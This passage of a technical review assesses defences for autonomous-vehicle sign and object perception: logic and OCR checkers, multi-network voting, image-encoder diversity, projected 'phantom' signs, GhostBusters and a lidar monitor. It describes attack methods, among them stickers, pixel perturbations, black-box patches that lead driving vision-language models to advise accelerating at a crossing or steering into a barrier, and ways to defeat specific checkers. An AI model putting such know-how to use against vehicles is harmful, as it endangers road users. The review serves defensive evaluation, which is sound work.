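Chaghazardi and colleagues do not state how many attacked pictures they used, but the number can be guessed from the percentages. A score of 6.6% fits one picture in 15, and Eykholt's team had photographed its signs from 15 positions. *A Logic-based Compositional Generalisation Approach for Robust Traffic Sign Detection* (Chaghazardi, Fallah and Tamaddoni-Nezhad, 2023), a companion paper, reports a second AdvCam score, 83.3%, for the same network design. If both papers used the same pictures, six is the smallest number that fits both AdvCam scores. The 100% score would then come from about 50 pictures of a few signs. Even if the pictures were independent, 15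 correct answers out of 15 would be compatible with an error rate of up to 18%.

The set of ordinary pictures was smaller. The companion paper lists ten stop signs and ten other signs. Aleph trained on eight of each, which left four pictures for testing. The team repeated the random draw a hundred times, which averages out chance differences between draws but adds no new pictures.

### SHOP, STOP AHEAD and Route 45

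The learned rule ignores shape and colour. Aleph could have learned a shorter rule, that every octagon is a stop sign, and the team doesn't explain why Aleph didn't. Perhaps the outline step made a mistake on at least one of the ordinary pictures.

A word counts as a close match if it has at least three letters in common with STOP. The companion paper gives "stp" and "top" as examples of accepted readings. SHOP also shares three letters with STOP, all in the same positions. If the code follows this description, a sign reading SHOP would pass as a stop sign, whatever its shape or colour. So would a STOP AHEAD sign, which only warns drivers of a stop sign further on. Since the rule made no mistakes on the ordinary pictures, the text reader can't have found a close match on any of the ten other signs.

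The companion paper adds a rule for 45 mph limits that requires only a number with the digits 45, so a Route 45 marker would satisfy it. Adding shape and colour conditions would prevent most of these false matches, but the detector would then miss more real signs. Loose matching also lets the detector recognise a stop sign when a sticker hides one letter.

Chaghazardi and colleagues describe their detector as "fully robust against adversarial attacks", which goes well beyond their evidence. The stickers and stains were designed to attack other networks, and nobody had tried to attack the text reader. The comparison is still informative because the German-sign network wasn't the original target either. The RP2 patterns fooled that network almost every time but left enough of the word legible for the text reader. This fits the idea that an attack transfers when two algorithms use the same features.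 But someone who knew the rule could cover two letters, leaving only two in common with STOP, and most drivers would still recognise the red octagon.

### Neural networks inside the checker

The learned rule gets all its evidence from EasyOCR, a free text-reading program. Chaghazardi and colleagues say in the companion paper that EasyOCR uses deep neural networks. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, one network, called CRAFT, finds the text in a picture, and another recognises the letters. The background remover, rembg, seems to be neural too, because the companion paper cites the research on U2-Net for it. U2-Net is a deep network that picks out the main object in a picture.

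The picture first passes through a neural network, and two more networks supply the word on which the label depends. Hand-designed routines find the colours and the outline, but the word-matching rule ignores both. That rule is therefore the only one of this logic-based detector's several non-neural parts that affects the answer. Anyone judging a safety claim should trace which components can change the output, since a list of components can mislead.

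This weakens the claim that the detector differs from a neural network, but doesn't refute it. The deepfake comparison in the previous section suggested that shared training data and pretraining often matter more than the broad type of network. A text reader learns from pictures of words, so it probably relies on different features than a sign classifier does. But the label "logic-based" no longer supports the claim, which now has to rest on tests of how the two behave. The detector is also harder to explain than it looks, because the rule shows why a sign with the word STOP passed, but not why the text reader found that word in the picture.

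### A text reader beside two sign networks

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) presents its text reader as one of several neural components. The reader comes from the keras-ocr package. According to PyPI's *keras-ocr* page, the package combines CRAFT with a letter-recognition network of the same general type as EasyOCR's. A designer would therefore gain little diversity by using both packages.

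The main classifier is Inception-V3, an image network that the team retrained on 18 types of American road sign. It labels the sign, while the text reader looks for words and matches them to a list of templates. If the two labels agree, the system accepts them. If they differ, it reports an attack and uses the text reader's label. If no template matches, because the sign has no text or the text reader missed it, the system classifies eight random crops of the picture with Inception-V3 and ten with ResNet-152, a second image network, and uses the most common label among the 18 crops.

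The team tested this on 1,451 pictures under four standard digital attacks, which alter the whole image slightly instead of adding a sticker. FGSM takes one large step along the gradient, while PGD and MIM take many small ones. All three could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. The fourth, C&W, searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

| Attack | Inception-V3 alone | With random crops only | Full hybrid |
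|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| FGSM | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| MIM | 10% | 53% | 87% |
| PGD | 8% | 58% | 87% |
| C&W | 13% | 89% | 89% |

The full hybrid did much better than Inception-V3 alone under every attack, without losing accuracy on ordinary signs. Against C&W, though, the random crops account for the whole gain. Against PGD, the text reader and ResNet-152 together added 29 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Khan and colleagues call the attacks white-box, but they used only Inception-V3's gradient and were not designed to fool the text reader or ResNet-152.

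The hybrid helped less with signs that had no words. Under PGD, it recognised 97% of stop signs but only 64% of roundabout signs and 73% of signs warning that a lane ends. It also recognised only 73% of 65 mph signs, despite their text, and mistook some for 55 mph signs, which the team attributes to the similarity of the digits 5 and 6. Since the hybrid uses the text reader's result whenever it disagrees with the main classifier, one misread digit can override a correct classification. The text reader was right on 99% of ordinary signs with text, so this did little harm in the laboratory.

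The checker may perform worse on the road. The pictures came from the LISA collection, which was recorded with dashboard cameras around San Diego. Signs in the collection range from 6 to about 167 pixels across, and on a stop sign 6 pixels across, each letter is about two pixels high. The team left out sign types with too few usable pictures, which reduced the number of types from 47 to 18.

### Eighteen small models and a set of weighted rules

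The most complete design of this kind uses every property from the start of this section. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Gürel, Qi and colleagues joined a main classifier to 18 auxiliary models for 12 types of German sign. Eight detect borders that a particular sign must have. Six detect borders that only one type of sign has, such as the stop sign's octagon. Three detect contents such as arrows, and the last reads digits.

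Two kinds of rule connect these models to the final label. A permissive rule says that a feature is enough to identify a sign: if the outline is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign. A preventative rule says that a sign must have a feature: if it is a stop sign, the outline is an octagon. Each rule has a weight. Leaving out a constant, the decision for "stop" depends on the score

D = ± w(main) + the weights of permissive models that fire − the weights of preventative models that don't

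where the sign before w(main) is plus if the main classifier's label is "stop" and minus if it is anything else. The system chooses "stop" when D is above zero.

In an invented example, the main classifier has weight 2 and there is one octagon model of each kind, each with weight 2.5. If stickers make the main classifier misread a stop sign but both octagon models fire, D = −2 + 2.5 = 0.5 and the system corrects the mistake. If the main classifier takes a round speed-limit sign for a stop sign, neither octagon model fires, so D = 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the system corrects that too. But if a branch hides the outline of a real stop sign, D is also −0.5, and the system rejects a correct reading.

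The weights come from training. The main classifier is almost always right on ordinary pictures, so training on them would give it such a large weight that the auxiliary models could never overrule it. The team therefore reversed the main classifier's output at random in a fixed share of the training examples. Reversing a larger share gives the auxiliary models more influence.

The auxiliary models divide neural and hand-designed work differently from the Surrey detector. Gürel and colleagues isolate the sign with GrabCut, an older, non-neural method, and extract its contents with an edge filter. They then pass the result to small neural networks, 17 of which share the main classifier's design. The border models receive only the border pixels, so they can't use the textures on the sign's face, whatever their design. This provides some diversity even though 18 networks share one design. An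 attack on those textures can still affect the border models if it makes GrabCut isolate the sign incorrectly.

The results below are for an ordinary main classifier. In the whole-image attacks, an attacker could change each pixel by up to the stated number of levels out of 255.

| Condition | Main classifier alone | With auxiliary models |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Whole-image attack, 8 levels | 43.1% | 71.8% |
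| Whole-image attack, 16 levels | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Whole-image attack, 32 levels | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| RP2 stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Low contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |
| Changed brightness | 85.5% | 89.6% |

The sticker result is the most impressive, but it comes from only 40 pictures of stop signs, with the stickers added digitally. The main classifier got two right and the full system got 35. The team also hardened the main classifier by training it on pictures with adversarial patches. Alone, the hardened classifier got 36 right, so hardening one network worked as well against stickers as adding 18 more. With both defences, the system got all 40 right. Hardening did not help against whole-image attacks, where the hardened classifier's accuracy at 8 levels was only 28.8% alone, compared with 68.0% with the auxiliary models added.

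In artificial fog, a common cause, the auxiliary models added less than two points. At low contrast, the gain was almost 15 points.

All these figures are somewhat optimistic. The team tried several shares of reversed training examples and reported the best results for each type of attack, using 80% for the whole-image attacks, 40% for the stickers and 20% for the weather-like changes. A car maker has to choose one share without knowing which attack the car will face. In a separate test with the share fixed at 50%, the system still beat the main classifier under all 46 attacks and corruptions tested. The attacks, like Khan's, mostly targeted the main classifier. The team also trained a single network to imitate the whole system and attacked that network, but the resulting examples did less damage than direct attacks on the main classifier, so this was not a very demanding test.

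Gürel and colleagues also prove that more auxiliary models make the system more accurate. In a simplified case with *n* models of each kind, the accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−2*n*(α − ε)²), where α is how often a model fires when it should and ε is how often it fires when it shouldn't. If α − ε is 0.5 and *n* is 8, the system is right at least 98% of the time. But the proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true label. All 18 auxiliary models depend on GrabCut, so if it fails to isolate the sign, they can all fail together, however many there are.

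### Coverage, inspection and false alarms

The Surrey rule has two conditions, so anyone can read it, test it on the word SHOP and find the flaw in a minute. Nobody can inspect the weights of 19 neural networks this way. This is a good reason to use a simple checker, provided that the simple part makes the decision.

A simple checker covers few signs. The German collection has 43 types, but Gürel's team used only 12 because writing rules and training detectors for all of them would have taken too much engineering work. Only six of the 12 have a unique border. Speed limit signs all have the same border, so a checker has to read their digits, probably with another neural network.

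A simple checker will also raise more false alarms. Even Gürel's elaborate system made about 67 mistakes on 3,888 ordinary test pictures, while the main classifier alone made about 24. A checker that uses a few fixed limits on colour and shape would probably do worse on faded, snow-covered or foreign signs, and each mistake that the main classifier doesn't share is a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds.

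A designer who wants an inspectable checker could limit it to signs with a distinctive outline, such as stop and yield signs, and have it return "cannot judge" when the sign is too small or the mask is broken. The car would then treat only a clear contradiction as a warning. This would remove many false alarms, but an attacker could disable the checker by covering part of the sign's edge, and the car would get no warning if the main classifier misread the same sign.

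## Using a second neural network as the checker

Because a checker built from shape and colour covers so few signs, some designers make the whole checker a neural network. It can learn all 43 German sign types from labelled photographs, and it is usually more accurate on faded or partly hidden signs. Like the main classifier, it gives every label a score, so the two are easy to compare. But two networks trained for the same job tend to rely on the same brittle features, so a designer has to find out how different the second network is from the first.

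### An idea borrowed from ordinary software

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) applies this idea to machine learning and lists what a designer can vary: the training data, the learning algorithm, the network's architecture (the number, type and arrangement of its layers) and the input that each version receives.

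Machida trained several classifiers on 62 types of Belgian road sign and tested them on 2,520 pictures. The most accurate was a convolutional network, the standard design for images, which misread 130. A simpler network of fully connected layers only misread 247. We can calculate from the published percentages how the two would have done with the convolutional network as the main classifier and the simpler one as the checker. Both misread the same 106 pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have shared about 13. The checker was right on 24 of the main classifier's 130 mistakes, and it misread 141 pictures that the main classifier had read correctly.

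A support vector machine, which isn't a neural network, would have caught 37 of the 130 mistakes and added 201 of its own. In this test, it would have caught more mistakes than the neural checker but also raised more false alarms.

The results behind these totals varied widely between signs. The simpler network made nearly twice as many mistakes overall, yet it read all 45 stop signs correctly, including the three that the convolutional network missed. Forty-five pictures are too few to prove much, but a designer who mainly wants to avoid misreading stop signs should count those errors separately.

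Varying the input takes fewer resources than the other options because it needs no second network. Machida gave the convolutional network four versions of each picture: the original, one shifted by two pixels, one rotated by 20 degrees and one with added noise. At least one of the four readings was right for 96.6% of the pictures, compared with 94.8% for the original alone. But all four were right for only 65.8%, so a system that compared them would have raised frequent alarms. The extra versions corrected none of the three mistakes on stop signs, and all four readings were right for only 13 of the 45 signs.

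Machida calls these two percentages coverage, the share of pictures that at least one version gets right, and certainty, the share that every version gets right. Coverage is the accuracy the system could reach if its adjudicator always knew which version to believe. A real vote can be much less accurate. On handwritten digits, Machida estimated that a majority vote of a network, a support vector machine and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) would be right 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the network alone, because the two weaker methods sometimes outvote it. The same calculation for the Belgian signs gives about 90.9% for the vote and 94.8% for the network.

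### Votes weighted by danger

Giving a strong version more votes can stop weaker ones from outvoting it. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, did this with three image networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, all trained on the same German signs. They also wanted the weights to reflect danger, so that a network that confuses two warning signs keeps more influence than one that reads a speed limit of 60 as 120.

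They first gave every possible mistake a penalty: 0 if it seemed harmless, 1 if its effects were minor and 10 if it could cause a serious accident. They then ran each network on half of the test pictures and calculated its average penalty per picture, *r*, which they call its risk score. Each network's weight is its share of the total when the risk scores are inverted:

weight of network *i* = (1/*r*ᵢ) ÷ (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃)

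The risk scores were about 0.087 for AlexNet, 0.036 for VGG16 and 0.019 for EfficientNetB0, which give weights of 0.126, 0.301 and 0.573. The penalties are judgement calls, and some look wrong. For example, reading a stop sign as "go right" gets a penalty of 0, although a car that made this mistake might cross the stop line without stopping.

The team compared several ways of voting. In weighted voting, each network puts its whole weight on one label. EfficientNetB0 holds more than half the weight, so its label always wins. In weighted soft voting, the system multiplies each network's score for each label by the network's weight and adds up the results. The other two networks can then outvote EfficientNetB0 when its confidence is low. For example, if EfficientNetB0 gives 0.5 to "80" and 0.4 to "30", while the other two both give 0.1 to "80" and 0.9 to "30", the total is 0.33 for "80" and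 0.61 for "30".

The table shows accuracy on the other half of the German test set, about 6,300 pictures. The attack is PGD, which here changes each pixel by up to 3% of its range. Serious mistakes are those with a penalty of 10.

| Reader | Ordinary signs | Under attack | Serious mistakes under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 46.90% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 56.77% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 55.47% | 118 |
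| Majority vote | 97.89% | 61.74% | 338 |
| Weighted vote | 98.16% | 60.74% | 62 |
| Weighted soft vote | 98.35% | 62.20% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues mostly compare the votes with AlexNet, which makes the gain under attack look like 15 points. Compared with VGG16, the best single network under attack, weighted soft voting gained 5.4 points, and even that may overstate the gain. The weighted vote should always match EfficientNetB0, and on ordinary signs it does, including in the number of serious mistakes. Under attack the two differ by more than five points, so the team probably used different attack pictures for the single networks and for the votes, or different weights. They don't say which network the attack pictures were designed to fool. If the pictures did differ, weighted soft voting should be compared with the weighted vote's 60.74%, and adding two more networks gained about a point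 and a half.

A better argument for soft voting is that majority voting, though about as accurate, made seven times as many serious mistakes. One likely reason is that when all three networks disagreed, majority voting used the label from AlexNet, which made serious mistakes more often than the other two.

Weighted soft voting still classified 98.15% of the signs correctly under FGSM, so that weaker attack hardly tests it. It misclassified more than a third of the signs under PGD. Gao and colleagues didn't count how often the networks disagreed, so we can't tell from their results how many of those errors a checker would have flagged.

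### Scoring a pair of detectors

Under Machida's coverage, a picture is either right or wrong. That works for a classifier that receives one sign at a time, but a detector can find three objects in a street scene and miss a fourth. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, therefore count objects instead of pictures.

In their example, a picture contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. At least one detector is right about two of the three objects, so coverage is 2/3. Both are right about only one, so certainty is 1/3. Under the older definition, both measures would be zero, because neither detector handled the whole picture correctly. The final scores are averages over all the pictures.

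False detections also count as objects, so a detector that makes them can raise a pair's coverage. Suppose one of the detectors also reports a car that isn't there. The picture now has four objects to judge, and the other detector is right about the fourth because it didn't report it. Coverage rises from 2/3 to 3/4, but certainty falls to 1/4. Coverage alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a checker.

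Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In the best pair, FCOS and SSD, at least one detector was correct on 92.9% of the objects (coverage), and both were correct on 67.8% (certainty). Exactly one was therefore correct on about 25%, and both were wrong on about 7%. If one were the main classifier and the other its checker, they would disagree on about a quarter of the objects even without an attack.

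The researchers conclude that detectors with different designs cover more of each other's errors, but their scores only partly support this. Pairs from the YOLO family, a popular series of fast detectors, scored low, but SSD and YOLOv5n, which come from different families, had the lowest score of all, 84.2%. RetinaNet and FCOS reached 91.3% even though both use the same standard network, ResNet-50, to extract features from the image. The scores also depend partly on how good each detector is on its own, and SSD was the weakest of the five that the team scored individually. A designer can therefore learn little from whether two detectors come from different families. None of the images contained an attack, such as a patch on a sign, so even a pair with high coverage could fail together under one.

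### One patch, three driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) did test attacks, on a newer kind of network called a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and answers in words. The three models tested, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, take in camera images of the road and describe what the car should do. A companion paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), reports that the team started with more than 20 such models and chose three that use only cameras, have public code and combine vision with language in different ways.

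The experiments used two scenes in CARLA. In the first, the car approaches a pedestrian crossing at 30 km/h while someone is crossing, and the attacker's pattern fills an advertising panel on a bus shelter. The pattern is meant to make the model recommend accelerating. In the second, the car drives at 85 km/h beside a concrete barrier, and a pattern on a billboard is meant to make the model recommend turning right, into the barrier.

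The team designed a pattern for each model without using the model's internals. They started from random noise, repeatedly tested small random changes on the model, and shifted the pattern towards the changes that brought the model's output closer to the dangerous advice. This took about 6,000 queries per pattern. They then tested each pattern on all three models, with five drives per combination. The table gives the share of frames at the crossing in which a model produced the dangerous advice.

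| Pattern designed for | Tested on Dolphins | Tested on OmniDrive | Tested on LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The companion paper reports dangerous advice in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames without any pattern, so even the lowest figure in the table is a very large increase.

The transfer rate is a pattern's success rate on another model divided by its success rate on the model it was designed for. The pattern for Dolphins succeeded 76.0% of the time on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate to OmniDrive is 58.3/76.0, or 77%. Fernandez and colleagues report rates from 73% to 91%. They give 85% for LeapVAD's pattern on OmniDrive, but by their own definition it should be 72.1/71.7, or 101%, which means the pattern worked at least as well on OmniDrive as on LeapVAD. They seem to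 have divided by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead, and the highway results contain the same error.

The patterns also kept working from frame to frame. In a separate analysis of the crossing, the transferred patterns produced the intended advice in 64.7% to 79.4% of frames. The companion paper found that failures lasted an average of 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames. If those frames were half a second apart, as in the rest of the work, the average failure lasted three to four seconds. A car at 30 km/h covers about 30 metres in that time, which is the full distance from which the pattern was visible.

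The team also combined the three models' answers as a defence. This lowered the attacks' success rate by 8 to 15 points, depending on the model, but they still worked more than half the time.

### Do related image encoders explain it?

Each of these models contains an image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the rest of the network to use. Training a good encoder from scratch is expensive, so developers often start with one that others have already trained on a huge collection of pictures. CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, is among the best known. If the main classifier and the checker both start from it, they may share its weaknesses, whatever their developers add afterwards.

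Fernandez and colleagues think similar encoders explain much of the transfer. They describe Dolphins and LeapVAD as using CLIP-based encoders and say that OmniDrive, which uses the EVA-02 encoder, is partly isolated from attacks on the other two. The corrected transfer rates contradict this, because transfer was strongest between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, which supposedly have unrelated encoders. Averaged over both directions at the crossing, it was 91% for that pair, 86% between Dolphins and LeapVAD, and 75% between Dolphins and OmniDrive.

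The encoders may be related after all, since the team also calls OmniDrive's encoder "EVA-CLIP", which suggests that it is partly based on CLIP too. The experiment used three models that differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the encoder's effect. The deepfake comparison described earlier, which matched 60 detectors property by property, is much better evidence that shared pretraining helps attacks transfer.

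These results may also not apply to road signs for other reasons. The tests took place in a simulator, and the models had only a camera. The models gave driving advice, whereas a sign classifier picks a label from a fixed list, and the patterns were on roadside advertisements, not signs. Two small sign classifiers might share more or fewer weaknesses than these models did. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that two large models from different developers will fail independently.

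### Teaching a sign reader with descriptions

In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), three of the same researchers, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, instead used a vision-language model to make an ordinary sign classifier harder to fool. They changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Machida's list didn't include this.

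A vision-language model first writes a sentence describing how each sign looks, for instance that it is red and octagonal. The text half of an open version of CLIP then converts these descriptions and the signs' names into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. The team trains the sign classifier to do three things at once: choose the right label, produce image features close to the description of the right sign, and give related scores to signs with related names. After training, they discard the language components, so the car runs a network of ordinary size and speed.

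The team trained four kinds of network this way on German and on American signs, then tested them on pictures with adversarial shadows, adversarial patches of light, and the printed patches from the 2018 stop-sign experiment (RP2). Accuracy improved in all 24 combinations of network, sign set and attack, by between 1 and 13 points. For example, one network's accuracy on shadowed German signs rose from 61.4% to 73.9%. The descriptions seem to matter, because accuracy on these pictures fell by 6.4 points when the team replaced them with irrelevant text.

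After the change, all four networks classified 99.99% of pictures of ordinary German signs correctly, up from 96% for two of them. This is surprisingly good for a method designed to counter attacks, and it would be worth having another group repeat the experiment.

For the physical test, the team printed two horizontal bars, attached them to a real 35 mph sign and photographed it from four distances between 76 cm and 4.58 metres. Each of the four networks read each photograph, and the new training raised the number of correct readings from 6 of 16 with ordinary training to 12. The improvement is large, but it comes from four photographs of one sign, all taken from much closer than the distance at which a car needs to read it.

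The attacks in these experiments were also easy to defend against. The team made the digital attack images using two other, fixed networks, and left attacks designed against the newly trained network to future work. Many defences that withstand such transferred attacks fail against attacks designed specifically for them.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues measured each network's accuracy separately, but two more robust networks can still fail on the same pictures. Training both the main classifier and the checker on the same descriptions would give them one more thing in common, much as adversarial training can make two networks more alike. It would be safer to train only one of them this way and then measure whether the two fail on different signs.

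### Finding what two networks share

For this purpose, two networks are different if something that makes one fail usually leaves the other working. The surest way to find out is to test both on the same pictures of ordinary signs, damaged signs and attacks. The attacks should include some made for the main classifier and some made for the checker, because transfer rates can differ between the two directions. At the crossing, the pattern made for LeapVAD had a transfer rate of 91% on Dolphins, while the pattern made for Dolphins had a rate of 82% on LeapVAD.

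Tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, so the designer should also trace where each network came from. For the encoder, this means finding out whose trained weights its developers started with, and where those weights came from. Two encoders with different names can have the same ancestor, as EVA-02 and CLIP may. If the documents don't show the origin, the designer can make attack pictures on the common public encoders and see whether both networks fail on the same ones. A high rate of shared failures would suggest a common origin or similar training, though a low rate wouldn't rule out either.

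The networks also need different training datasets. Gao's three networks had different architectures but learned from the same pictures. If those pictures include no snow-covered signs, none of the networks has learned to read one. The 2016 digit experiments suggest that splitting one dataset in two helps less than it seems to. Pictures from another country or another camera would help more, provided the signs have the same meaning.

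Shared preprocessing is easy to overlook as a source of error because it usually happens outside both networks. Suppose one program finds the sign, crops it, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and sends the result to the main classifier and the checker. If the program cuts off half the sign, both networks receive the same bad picture, and their agreement doesn't show that the classification is correct. The designer can give the checker its own detector and resizing code, working from the full camera image, though both networks still depend on the camera and its image processor. A simple test is to introduce a fault at each step, such as shifting the crop to one side, and see whether it reaches both networks.

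Buying the checker from a second supplier doesn't by itself make the two networks independent. Both suppliers may use the same public encoder, train on the same German traffic signs, or pay the same firm to label their photographs. A car maker can require each supplier to name its starting weights, datasets, labelling firms and preprocessing software, and to report any later change. The car maker needs to compare the two lists again after every software update, because a supplier that switches to a popular encoder could make its network more accurate but also more like the other one.

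## Checking a scene with depth, motion and other sensors

Two networks that both judge a sign by its appearance can share a weakness, however carefully a designer separates their training. A checker can avoid some of these weaknesses by measuring whether there is a solid object at that spot, how far away it is, and whether it moves through the picture as a real object would. For example, a stop sign projected onto a wall can have the right colours and letters, but there is no solid sign there.

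### Three paths in one Bosch camera

Bosch's *Better than a pair of eyes* announced a front camera, due in vehicles in 2019, that runs several algorithms on the same pictures. Bosch describes three main paths. The first uses preprogrammed algorithms to recognise the typical look of vehicles, cyclists and road markings. The second tracks how pixels move from frame to frame (optical flow) and uses this to build a rough three-dimensional model of the scene (structure from motion). It finds raised objects along the roadside, such as kerbs and safety barriers. The third uses neural networks trained to classify objects such as parked cars and to tell the road surface from the ground beside it.

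The preprogrammed and neural paths can both confirm that something looks like a car, so a life-size photograph of a car might pass both checks. The motion path can confirm that something sticks up from the ground at a certain place, but it can't identify the object. It is probably the least capable of the three in ordinary driving, but the most likely to detect that a picture is flat.

Neither account gives error rates or describes comparing the paths to detect tampering. For road signs, the company mentions only a text reader that displays words and numbers on the dashboard. The company's 2020 sign check may rely on the same camera, but these descriptions don't confirm it.

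### Distance from a moving camera

Suppose a sign stands 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side of the car's path. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (a measure of its magnification) shows the sign 1,000 × 4/40 = 100 pixels from the centre of the picture. After the car has driven 2 metres, the sign is 38 metres ahead and appears at 105.26 pixels. The software doesn't know how far away the sign is, but it has both positions in the picture, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the distance driven, *d*. From these it can calculate how far away the sign was in the first picture:

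distance = *d* × *x*₂ ÷ (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

This gives 2 × 105.26 ÷ 5.26, or 40 metres. Structure from motion does this kind of calculation for many points at once.

The result is sensitive to small errors. If the software places the sign one pixel too far in or out in the second picture, the answer becomes 49 or 34 metres. After 10 metres of driving, the same error shifts the answer by only about a metre. The method is weakest directly in front of the car. A point half a metre off the car's path at the same distance moves by less than a pixel over the first 2 metres. The method also assumes that the object stands still. A car ahead travelling at the same speed stays in the same place in the picture, so the formula puts it infinitely far away.

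A car's motion can reveal that a seemingly solid object is a flat picture on the road. For example, a camera 1.4 metres above the road might see a one-metre-tall child 20 metres away. To look the same, a flat picture would have to stretch along the road from the child's feet at 20 metres to the head at 70 metres. Both heads would first appear 20 pixels below the horizon. After the car had driven 5 metres, the real child's head would appear 26.7 pixels below the horizon and the painted one 21.5. A motion check can measure this five-pixel difference, which a single image taken from the right spot would not show.

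*PHANTOM* (2025) studied pictures of this kind, which look three-dimensional only from certain positions. Inside a common object detector, the features of ordinary and deceptive pictures correlated at about 0.97, so a second network that judges appearance would probably accept the deceptive ones too. *PHANTOM* argues that adversarial training can't cover all the possible geometric variations. A motion check wouldn't need an example of each variation, but the car would have to drive several metres before the check was reliable.

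### Projected signs that stopped a Tesla

A stop sign is flat, so measuring its 3D shape doesn't distinguish it from a flat picture of one. In experiments at Ben-Gurion University, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tried such pictures, called phantom signs, on a Tesla Model X and on the Mobileye 630, a camera system that warns the driver (*Phantom of the ADAS*, 2020).

Nassi and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla towards it with the cruise control set to 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph. In another test, they inserted a stop sign into a fast-food advertisement for half a second and played the advertisement on a television screen standing in for a digital billboard. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. They report that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds was enough, which is two or three frames for a camera that takes twenty pictures a second. When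 they tested different durations on a white screen in front of the stationary car, the car detected every sign shown for more than 416 milliseconds.

The Mobileye also reported projected signs as real. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a further test in which the Mobileye 630 PRO accepted signs projected onto the leaves of a tree. The researchers concluded that it identified signs by their shape and ignored their colour and surroundings.

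The Tesla had a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which should have detected a projected pedestrian as an obstacle. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and brakes for anything the camera detects, even if the other sensors don't confirm it. This is a guess, since Tesla's software is closed, but such a policy would be reasonable for pedestrians. Under that policy, adding a sensor doesn't by itself protect a car from phantoms.

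### Four judges of whether a sign is real

The team's defence, GhostBusters, needs no sensor except the camera. When the main system finds a sign, four small neural networks each judge a different property:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the sign in colour and looks for leaves, bricks or other unlikely materials.
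- The light network receives only the brightness of each pixel, because projections usually emit more light than real signs reflect.
- The depth network receives a picture of the optical flow, which shows how the sign and its surroundings move as the car drives.

A fifth network makes the final decision from the four networks' internal signals, which hold more detail than four yes-or-no answers. The whole system takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card.

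The researchers filmed real signs while driving around a city at night, and filmed phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. They used 20,432 of these pictures for training and 5,108 for testing, plus a separate set of street scenes for the context network. GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%, so dividing the work among four networks cut the number of missed phantoms to a quarter. Removing any one of the four made the results worse. The four networks did not all give the same answer on 90% of the pictures.

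Seven published sign detectors, used alone, accepted between 81.2% and 99.7% of the phantoms as real. The paper gives the phantoms' success rate with GhostBusters as 0.01% in one passage and below 1% in another. The larger figure is more plausible, since 0.01% of 5,108 pictures is less than one picture.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because the researchers adjusted the decision threshold to reach zero. Even without that adjustment, and even if all 5,108 pictures had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a fleet that encounters a million stop signs could get almost 600 false alarms. If the researchers split individual frames at random, near-identical pictures from the same drive ended up in both the training and test sets. All the real signs came from night drives and all the phantoms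 from projectors, so the result may not hold in daylight or for the billboard attack that stopped the Tesla.

An attacker would find it hard to fool all four judges at once, because they control the projected pixels but have little control over the wall behind the projection or how that wall moves through the picture. Under eight attacks designed with knowledge of the networks, the committee's accuracy was on average more than 50 points higher than any single judge's.

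GhostBusters checks whether a sign is real, not whether the perception system has labelled it correctly, so it defends only against phantom signs. A real stop sign with stickers on it stands in a normal place, reflects light normally and appears to move like any other sign. The surface network might detect the stickers, but it was not trained to.

### Intel's lidar monitor

Lidar measures distance directly, so it can also reveal solid objects that the main system missed. In an ordinary car, this matters more for obstacles than for signs. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor built at Intel that checks whether the main system has overlooked anything the car could hit.

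The monitor first estimates the road's height from the lowest lidar points, using the road's gentler slope to distinguish it from obstacles. It then scores how likely each point is to belong to an obstacle. Points well above the road, but low enough for the car to hit, score highest. For points that score between 0.5 and 0.9, the monitor consults two neural networks, one using lidar and the other using the camera. It always keeps points that score above 0.9, so an error in either network can't hide an obvious obstacle.

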